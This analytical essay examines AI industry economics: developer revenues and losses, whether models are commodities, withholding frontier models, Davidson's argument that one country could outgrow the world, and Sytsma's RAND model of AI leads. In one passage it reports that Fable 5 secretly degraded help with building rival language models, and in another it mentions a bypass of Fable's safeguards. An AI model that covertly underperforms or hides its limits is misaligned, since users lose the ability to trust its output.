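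Nordhaus's figure is a reasonable starting point for AI, but it is an average over a whole economy. It includes many improvements that anybody could copy and some, such as patented drugs, that earned their inventors far more. It also comes from a period when no single innovation could do most kinds of work or help produce its own successor. If using AI to do AI research made a developer's lead last for decades, the lower rows of the table would be more relevant. AI developers have little reason to expect much more than other innovators received if the current lags persist.

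If AI raised annual world output from $100 trillion to $150 trillion, 2% of the gain would still be $1 trillion a year. But Nordhaus's estimate covers all innovators together, so developers, chip designers and others would have to share that sum.

### Prices and company accounts

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fast. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that matching GPT-3.5's score on the MMLU benchmark cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, about a 280-fold drop. Competition can explain only part of this, because smaller models and better chips also made the same performance cheaper to provide.

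Prices of open-weight models can rise too. DeepSeek initially charged $0.28 per million output tokens for V3, then $1.10 from February 2025, when an introductory offer ended. A low price may therefore be a temporary subsidy. But DeepSeek had published the weights, so other companies could run the same model, which limited how far above their costs DeepSeek could set its price.

Revenue has grown even as prices have fallen. Customers move to newer models and give them longer jobs. In Zhang and Zhang's calibration, an advanced agent uses ten times as many tokens as a simple question. With that increase, spending per job would double even if the price per token fell by 80%.

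Anthropic's filings now provide better figures than the estimates investors used to circulate. The table combines them with reports of what OpenAI told its investors. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue comes from Tully, and its operating results come from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and its losses from Landymore. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is calculated from the reported growth of about 50%.

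| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating result, second quarter | $0.97 billion profit | $10.1 billion loss |
| Operating result, third quarter | $0.57 billion loss | over $10.9 billion loss |

The two companies' operating results may not be strictly comparable, since OpenAI's figures appear to leave out some costs, but the difference between the results is too large for that to matter much. OpenAI spent more than $2 for every dollar it took in during the third quarter, down from roughly $2.50 in the second.

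Anthropic's results vary widely by measure. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge related to financing agreements. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which excludes costs such as paying staff in shares. The operating results in the table fall between these two. They are the most useful for judging whether customers pay more than the business costs to run, and they show Anthropic roughly breaking even.

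Reports of OpenAI's 2025 loss also differ. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports a loss of $21 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reports a loss of about $38.5 billion. Spending of $34 billion minus revenue of $13 billion is $21 billion, so the larger figure must include items outside ordinary revenue and spending.

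Losses do not prove that a developer could never be profitable, because both companies are paying for research and growth. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, less than half its revenue. At the end of 2025, it had earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. But a developer cannot stop research and just collect the profit. In Zhang and Zhang's economic model, an AI system that stops improving loses nearly 30% of its economic value a year if the frontier advances 10% a year. Much of the spending that looks like investment in growth may therefore be the cost of keeping existing customers.

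Anthropic's third quarter also fits Teece's argument about scarce complements. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion as demand grew, but it went from an operating profit to a loss because it spent $5 billion on short-term compute. Much of what customers paid went to companies that had chips available.

### Commodities or a market for two

Grogan argues that models are already commodities because training data comes mostly from the public internet, efficient training methods are public, and DeepSeek matched o1 for under $6 million. That figure is misleading because it covers a final training run but not the research and failed experiments before it. His argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's sales after he published it in March 2026, since businesses would be unlikely to pay much more for an interchangeable product. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter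 to $17 billion in the third, although much cheaper open-weight models were available. The number of customers paying it more than $100,000 a year had grown from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900.

Others see sales concentrating in two firms. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). These figures suggest that two developers can become very large while many others offer similar systems. They do not give market shares, because companies such as Google and Microsoft do not publish comparable revenue for their models.

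Size has not made either OpenAI's or Anthropic's position secure. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about $2.6 billion, and OpenAI's was several times that. A year later, Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. Such a quick reversal suggests that users' data and switching costs had not locked in OpenAI's lead, though the two companies had partly different customers, with OpenAI stronger among consumers.

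Anthropic then came under similar pressure. Its revenue grew about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters but by less than 50% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to disappointing versions of Claude Opus and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Companies usually exaggerate their risks in such documents, but this claim is still odd if Anthropic's existing lead was supposed to keep it ahead.

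*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) separates whether models become interchangeable from how much capital a developer needs to build a competitive one. The commodity debate tends to combine these two questions. Their possible answers give four scenarios.

| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | **Generic AI:** applications and distribution gain most | **Brent Crude AI:** few companies can produce models, and infrastructure gains most |
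| Models differ | **Specialized Frontiers:** developers with proprietary data keep leads in particular fields | **Big AI:** a few developers earn oligopoly profits |

The accounts for 2026 fit Big AI best. Customers pay a premium for particular models, and Anthropic's commitments suggest that competing at the top takes hundreds of billions of dollars. But a developer keeps that premium only while its models stay ahead, and the top seller has changed quickly, which suggests that customers are willing to switch. If the leading models became so good that few customers noticed the difference, the industry would move towards Brent Crude AI without becoming cheaper to enter. Developers could then have high revenue and very little profit, like the three firms in the fixed-cost example.

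Gahntz concludes that chip and compute providers win in all four scenarios, and that only the Big AI scenario justifies the leading developers' valuations. Even that scenario has several sellers. The valuations are also far lower than the winner-take-all argument implies. Tully reported an expected value of up to $2 trillion for Anthropic. At 25 times annual profit, that would require a profit of $80 billion a year, or 0.08% of world output. A company certain to earn half of world output would be worth about $1,250 trillion at the same multiple. An investor who paid $2 trillion for Anthropic only for the chance of that outcome would be assuming odds of about 1 in 600. Investors may be wrong, or may expect governments to tax or seize such a fortune, but they are not pricing Anthropic as the likely owner of most of the world's income.

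## Whether a leader could gain more by keeping its system to itself

Competition among sellers limits a developer's profit only if the developer sells access to its system. A company with a large lead could instead keep its best system to itself and use it to do research, trade in financial markets or start businesses in other industries. In the first half of this section, "the leader" means a company, while Tom Davidson's argument in the second half is mainly about countries.

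### What withholding gains and costs

In the pricing example above, a task is worth $100 when the leader's model does it and $90 when a rival's does, and the leader earns $10 by selling access to its model. Suppose the task is legal work, and the leader opens its own law firm instead of selling to existing ones. Other firms can still use the rival's model, so clients will pay the leader's firm only about $10 more than they pay the others. The leader has the same $10 advantage, but now has to pay for offices, licences and insurance. If no rival could do the task, the leader could collect nearly $100 by selling access, so it would still have little reason to open a law firm.

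Keeping the system private makes more sense when selling it would shorten the lead, for example because rivals distil the model. Suppose the lead lasts four months if the leader sells and eight if it does not, and selling earns an extra $3 billion a month while the lead lasts. Selling then earns an extra $12 billion in total, so private use is better only if it earns more than $1.5 billion a month over the eight months.

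Keeping a system private also makes sense when its output is worth more if nobody else has it. A forecast of share prices is like this, though large trades move prices against the trader, which limits the profit. AI research is a more important case. A model that speeds up its developer's research will also speed up a rival's once the rival can buy it.

The leader can reduce the cost of withholding its best system by selling its second-best. If the second-best is still better than anything a rival offers, the leader gives up only the extra revenue the best system would have brought in.

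Giving up all revenue would be much harder, because revenue pays for compute. A developer that uses half of its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, could double its research compute at once by closing its service. But Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer would double its compute in about six months anyway, and closing the service would remove the income that pays for later growth. Investors might cover the gap for a while, but Anthropic's supply contracts already commit it to paying more each year than it currently earns.

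The leader would also lose data about how people use its system. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that real use is the most powerful source of further improvement, and that this is a major reason developers subsidise subscriptions. It cites an estimate that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of tokens for Claude or $14,000 worth for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A developer that used its model only internally would still collect data, but mostly about its own kinds of work.

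Finally, an AI system does not come with the other things a business needs. A company whose AI designs a better battery still needs land, a factory, workers and permits, and a new drug still has to go through trials. The company could license its design to a manufacturer, but would then have to share the profit and reveal how the product works. A software business needs fewer of these things. Stratechery expects AI developers to try to replace software companies, because serving users directly makes customers less likely to leave and brings in more usage data. Developers can do this while still selling access to their models.

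### Unreleased and restricted models in 2026

OpenAI has used several models for research before releasing them. In May 2026 it announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. In October the company published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, which had produced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

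In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that advised OpenAI on releasing its model's proofs, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use. It warns of a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. A private model can evidently give its owner a large lead in a field of research. But OpenAI gave the proofs away and says it is working to release the model, so the case is weak evidence that withholding a model is profitable.

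Some of the delay is development time, since OpenAI tests models on open problems before they are finished, and safety requirements can add to it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, says GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards for a model at that level. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported Astra's release about a week later.

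Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has approved, such as security teams and life scientists, but it does not keep the underlying model from the public. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anybody can buy the same model as Fable 5.2, which has extra safeguards that block or limit help with risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Anthropic is not using the restriction to charge approved customers more.

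The history of these models also suggests that Anthropic wanted to sell them as soon as it thought it safely could. It gave a few partners a preview in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access by early June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to everybody a week later, less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were sufficient. A chip shortage may also have contributed to the delay.

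Other limits on Fable protect Anthropic from competitors. Fable 5 blocked requests that looked like distillation. At launch, it also deliberately gave weaker help with building advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own, but the rule would have slowed its competitors whatever their safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares this restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing products. After an outcry, Anthropic made the restriction visible, so that Fable either refused such requests or passed them to a weaker model.

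What a company does when safeguards improve can help distinguish the two motives. A company that withholds a model only for safety should then release it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, while one that withholds it for profit should keep it private even when release would be safe. Limits on distillation and on building rival models are therefore better evidence of a commercial motive than Mythos's approval process, although a company may have both motives.

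Governments can also force a company to withhold a model. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted the company's private use of the models as well as its sales. Anthropic cut off every customer to comply (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The order came after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. By 1 July the models were returning with a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

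A developer can also sell a model's results while restricting access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service in which Mythos scans a customer's code for security flaws and suggests repairs, but the customer cannot ask Mythos arbitrary questions. Anthropic's stated purpose is safety, but a company worried about distillation could use the same approach to earn revenue while giving rivals much less to train on.

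### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might use an AI lead to make its economy grow faster than everybody else's. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. If his conclusions, which he calls tentative, are right, a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

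Countries' output has recently grown roughly exponentially. If two economies both grow 3% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson expects this to change after AGI, which in his essay includes the automation of physical labour. A country could then spend its output on chips and robots, which would serve as additional workers and produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

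He illustrates the idea with this equation:

*Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*).

*Y* is output after *t* years, *Y*₀ is output at the start, and *k* is a constant. The equation implies a growth rate of *k* × *Y*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows two economies that start with outputs of 60 and 40 and have no contact. With *k* = 0.0005, they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year.

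| Year | First economy | Second economy | First economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Four months after the last row, the first economy's output becomes infinite, while the second's has only reached 120. This is because 1/*Y* falls by the same amount, *k*, every year in both economies, so the gap between their values of 1/*Y* stays at 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120. When the first economy's 1/*Y* reaches zero, the second's is still 1/120.

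No real economy can grow without limit, so the argument works only if growth becomes very fast before resources or technology run out. Davidson calculates how fast in a footnote to the essay. A country whose output is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth, and it stays 14 years ahead if both follow the same growth path. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

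### Trade and foreign supply

Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. If world output starts at 100, the same equation has American output rising only from 25 to 37.5 by the time the bloc's output becomes infinite. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

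He thinks an AI lead could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States now produces about a third as much as the rest of the world combined, and if that ratio rose eightfold, it would produce 73% of world output. The same increase would give China about two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain started from a small share and later lost its lead as other countries industrialised. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they would not need such an increase.

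A country with most of the world's output would still depend on others for essential goods. No country can make advanced chips alone, because the supply chain runs through many countries and includes machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds, but the leader would keep its share of the total and could still extend its lead. It might also stop trading gradually, or threaten to stop in order to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

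In the example, cutting both economies to a third would delay the point of unlimited growth from year 33 to year 100. If the leader were already growing at 100% a year, the delay would be only two years, which supports Davidson's view that a country might accept the loss. But the leader might lose a larger share of its output than its rival. If the economy of 60 fell to a third and the economy of 40 only to half, both would produce 20, and the lead would be gone. The leader would therefore have to make sure that its rivals depended on it at least as much as it depended on them.

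### Imitation

Davidson considers imitation the most serious objection. The leader has to discover new technologies, while other countries can copy them, as Japan and China did during their periods of rapid growth. AI methods spread through announcements, hacking and the models' answers, and a buyer can take a robot apart to see how it works.

He expects a lot of imitation by default, because the leader would need other countries' physical resources. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn more by selling to a German manufacturer, for example, than by leaving its factories unused. Their AI would show German workers how to build advanced robots, and those robots would build more robots. If several American companies competed for the contract, the manufacturer might keep most of the gains. Even if a monopoly seller took most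 of the profit, the robots and much of the know-how would stay in Germany.

When an American company sells its technology abroad, it makes money but also helps the buyer's country learn to make the technology itself. The company has no reason to take that second effect into account, so to prevent it, the American government would have to ban sales that benefit both parties. A ban would lower American income in the short run and might send customers to Chinese companies.

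However, countries do not automatically catch up by copying. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving notes that Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about one twenty-fifth today. Poor countries could fall much further behind after AGI for the same reason. Germany and China would be much harder to leave behind because they already have factories and engineers.

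A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks that Davidson overestimates imitation. If AI systems did the research, no people would know the important secrets, so nobody could leak or sell them. Even a small nation might then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. This argument is good for AI methods but weaker for products, which foreigners could still study. Progress in software might also level off long before the leader had built enough factories. Other countries could then catch up in AI while most of the industrial growth was still to come.

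### Precedent and Davidson's conclusion

The last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc for fear that some of its members would later form a smaller bloc and outgrow the rest. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop everyone. A shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away.

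He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States might also attempt it. Existing controls are only limited evidence that the first route would work. They have left China with far less compute, but Chinese models remain well under a year behind, largely because methods still spread.

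Davidson also considers how a temporary lead could become permanent. Followers would eventually catch up once technology reached its limits, but a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead could stay ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so those resources far exceed what is available here. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of them, though, and Davidson leaves open whether it could take nearly all of them.

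### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by being the first to automate its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before another company caught up.

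The world has roughly $400 trillion of such physical capital, far too much to buy. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it with nine months left before its monopoly ends. If that capital could build a copy of itself every month, it would double nine times and reach $512 trillion. But he estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion even if nobody else built anything. With a lead of only four months, its capital would have to double every two weeks to reach that total.

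Davidson later added that the relevant technology would come after a software intelligence explosion, which makes such fast doubling more plausible. It is also easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help others catch up. Davidson still considers the outcome unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to intervene. Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers on the day the American government ordered it to restrict them. A company with a monopoly on frontier AI might be harder to control, since Davidson expects it to use its months in the lead to make the government dependent on its services.

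## A model of when a lead grows and when it fades

A country can use a lead in AI to improve its technology further and to buy more chips, while other countries copy what it has done. In a February 2026 RAND report, Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, to find out when the lead grows and when it fades. In this section, "the leader" means a country or a bloc of countries.

Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance. The term refers to resources, not whether the leader wants to dominate anyone. A decisive strategic advantage could produce a decisive economic one, but Sytsma argues that a modest lead could too if the feedback is strong enough.

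### The gaps between two economies

The model follows four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- *x*, the technology gap, is the difference in how productive labour is, whether people or AI systems do the work.
- *z*, the deployment gap, is the difference in how much AI labour the economy uses.
- *h*, the hardware gap, is the difference in the chips, data centres and power available to run AI.
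- *k*, the capital gap, is the difference in ordinary capital per person, such as buildings and machines.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's. When a gap doubles, the ratio squares, so a ratio of 2 becomes 4 after one doubling and 16 after two. If a gap grows by a steady percentage, the ratio therefore grows faster and faster.

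The gap in income per person, *y*, combines the others. Capital earns 30% of income in the model, so

*y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*).

Three equations give the yearly change in technology, deployment and hardware:

d*x*/d*t* = φ + λ_x × *x* + β × min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = ξ + ρ × *x* + λ_z × *z* − τ × max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = ψ + μ × *y* + λ_h × *h*

The constants φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start. They widen the gaps for 3 to 24 months and then fade. If φ is 0.5, for example, the leader's technology is about 65% better after a year. The other coefficients determine how the gaps change after the head start fades.

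| Coefficient | What it does | Range simulated | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_x | Shrinks the technology gap if negative, widens it if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge; estimates of a software intelligence explosion |
| λ_z | Shrinks the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λ_h | Shrinks the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
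| β | Turns experience from deployment into better technology | 0 to 1 | None |
| ρ | Turns better technology into more deployment | 0 to 1 | None |
| μ | Turns higher income into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | Spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure |
| τ | Holds deployment back when hardware is scarce | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |

Hardware is scarce when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. The leader then wants to use more AI than its chips can run, so *h* replaces *z* in the income equation and limits how much the leader learns from deployment. Because this test compares gaps, two countries equally short of chips would count as having plenty.

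Capital adjusts in one of two ways. If investors respond at once, *k* equals *x* + *z*, and so does *y*. If they respond slowly, *k* moves towards *y* at a rate δ of 7% to 12% a year.

### What makes a lead grow

The simplest cause is self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ_x), which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. Better AI then speeds up the leader's research more than copying helps the follower, so the technology gap widens even if deployment and hardware contribute nothing.

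If λ_x is negative, a lead can still grow through deployment feedback. Suppose hardware is ample and the deployment gap stays at some value *z*. Learning widens the technology gap and copying narrows it, until it settles at (β/−λ_x) × *z*. A technology gap of *x* would in turn support a deployment gap of (ρ/−λ_z) × *x*. Going once round this loop multiplies the gap by βρ/(λ_x × λ_z). If the result is above 1, each gap supports a larger one, so the lead grows when

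β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy more only by adding hardware. It earns more, spends part of the income on chips, learns from running more AI, and earns more again. With fast capital, income is *x* + *h*, so a technology gap of *x* supports a hardware gap of μ/(−λ_h − μ) × *x*. The lead then grows when

β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ).

This assumes that μ is smaller than −λ_h. Otherwise the hardware gap would sustain itself even with equal technology.

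Capital that adjusts slowly delays income growth but does not change either threshold. Capital does not affect technology or deployment when hardware is ample. When hardware is scarce, capital eventually catches up with income, and the same inequality applies.

### The "stable gap" and other cases

In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, whether the lead grows or fades depends on hardware. All three λ coefficients are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With ample hardware, the lead grows because β × ρ is 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.0225. With scarce hardware, it fades because β × μ is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.015.

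The lead fades slowly, though. With fast capital, these coefficients imply that the gap shrinks by about 2% a year and takes 32 years to halve. A leader with twice the follower's income would still have about 1.6 times as much after 20 years. With ample hardware, the same gap would double every five years, and the leader would reach a hundredfold advantage in about 14 years.

However, the lead cannot stay on the ample-hardware path, because the deployment gap there grows to more than three times the hardware gap that reinvested income can support. Hardware becomes scarce, and the lead starts to fade.

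The table compares this case with Sytsma's other examples. The rates are calculated from his coefficients, assuming fast capital. The last column shows which of the two rates eventually applies.

| Case | λ_x | Yearly change in gap, ample hardware | Yearly change in gap, scarce hardware | Hardware in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −18% | −22% | Scarce |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | +13% | −2% | Scarce |
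| Development flywheel | −0.20 | +70% | +15% | Scarce |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | +14% | +20% | Ample |

The flywheel case has no self-reinforcing technology, yet the lead eventually grows about as fast as in the intelligence explosion. This requires very strong feedback, with β and ρ both at 0.9. Even then, scarce hardware cuts the growth rate from 70% to 15%.

### The 4,000 simulations

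Since nobody knows the coefficients, Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The runs covered four lengths of head start, each with fast and slow capital. He separately counted the runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio from equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If such a leader spent 10% of its income on hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower produced in ten.

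| Length of head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but less than 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

Across all lengths, the lead faded in about 21% of runs and reached a hundredfold in about 51%. It reached a hundredfold in 54% of runs with fast capital and 47% with slow capital. Lowering the threshold to fiftyfold would add only about one percentage point.

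A longer head start made extreme leads more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. The coefficients in the equations do not depend on the size of the gap, so a large lead fades under the same conditions as a small one.

Many of the growing leads were small. In the runs where the lead grew without reaching a hundredfold, the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. Sytsma counts these leads as decisive economic advantages because the gap would eventually become enormous if nothing changed. But a country with 1.3 times its rival's income does not dominate it in any ordinary sense.

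Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the hundredfold runs. Of the other 82 runs, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and only two on deployment feedback alone. Leads that began with deployment feedback usually hit a hardware shortage, as in the "stable gap" case, and kept growing only if reinvestment was strong enough. The median time to a hundredfold lead was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's summary, though some explosions took only three years.

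### What the follower can do

Sytsma then reran the hundredfold cases with the follower responding with one of two policies once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the lead below a hundredfold until year 20.

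| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial works well against reinvestment because it weakens several steps of the loop at once. Some of the successes may only be delays, since a lead that reached a hundredfold in year 21 would count as prevented. But under strong denial, the final lead was below fiftyfold in 86% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology.

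These successes fit awkwardly with the definition of a decisive economic advantage, under which the follower's policies cannot restore the balance. If denial stops a lead from growing, the leader did not have a decisive advantage by that definition, even though the gap had been growing.

The policies do poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because of the sizes Sytsma chose for them. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, while positive values of λ_x in the simulations run up to 0.50, so the policy makes λ_x negative in only about 12% of the draws that start above zero. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would do better, if a follower could carry it out.

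Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if the follower acted early but only 12% at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, however, strength mattered a great deal: moving from weak to strong denial at the same fivefold gap raised the success rate from 30% to 93%. Strong denial also worked about equally well across the early starting points in those runs.

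### How the ranges shape the results

The simulations cannot give the probability that a lead will become decisive. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws made technology self-reinforcing from the start. In this model, any positive λ_x makes the lead grow, even if it is small and the other feedback is weak. The chosen range therefore guaranteed that most runs would diverge.

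About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λ_x, and by the published counts, 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold lead. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5%) did. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance, and accepted all the other ranges, would expect a hundredfold lead in about 13% of cases. With a 50% chance, the figure would be 42%. So the model's result depends mostly on one of its inputs, whether AI research by AI can outpace copying.

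The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software improves by 1.4 logarithmic units a year and that automated research would quadruple this rate, adding 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 units a year. He assumes that half of software progress affects the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying, which gives 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53. This is how much the gap would grow each year if only the leader had automated its research, so it should enter the equation as a constant, like φ. Sytsma instead uses it as λ_x, which multiplies the gap.

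If a technology gap of 0.5 grew by a constant 0.5 a year, it would reach 5.5 after ten years, making the leader's technology about 245 times as good as the follower's. With λ_x at 0.50 and no other feedback, the gap would reach 74 over the same period, a ratio of about 10^32. Constant growth still produces a very large lead, but only if the follower goes ten years without automating its own research.

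The lower limit of −0.30 may not be low enough. At that rate, the technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve, although rivals have often matched new AI capabilities within months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader, or about −1.28 on a yearly scale. Putting that value into the "stable gap" case raises the threshold for deployment feedback from 0.0225 to 0.192, so the lead fades even with ample hardware. But Gan did not measure the rate; he chose it to fit a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped. It also isn't directly comparable with λ_x, which combines copying with the acceleration of research, because Gan's model represents that acceleration separately.

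### Human labour, fixed coefficients and trade

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so additional AI never runs into work that only people can do. In an appendix he relaxes this and finds that deployment then counts for less while people remain important. A difference in AI use affects labour's output in proportion to

(η*a*)^ε/(1 + (η*a*)^ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here η*a* is AI labour per worker, measured in human equivalents, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. If σ is 2, the factor is 50% when AI does as much work as people and 91% when it does 100 times as much. Sytsma concludes that the model approaches its original form as AI spreads.

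That holds only if σ is above 1. If people and AI are complements, as in the house-building example, the factor falls towards zero as AI becomes abundant. With σ at 0.5, a leader with unlimited AI would have only twice the effective labour of a follower with one unit of AI labour per worker. Deployment feedback and hardware reinvestment would weaken as the leader added AI, because both work through deployment. Self-reinforcing technology could still widen the gap, because in the model better technology also makes human workers more productive.

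The coefficients also stay fixed for 20 years, however large the gap becomes. Copying might speed up as a follower falls further behind, because it has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that some leads that grow without limit in his model would then level off at a very large but finite size.

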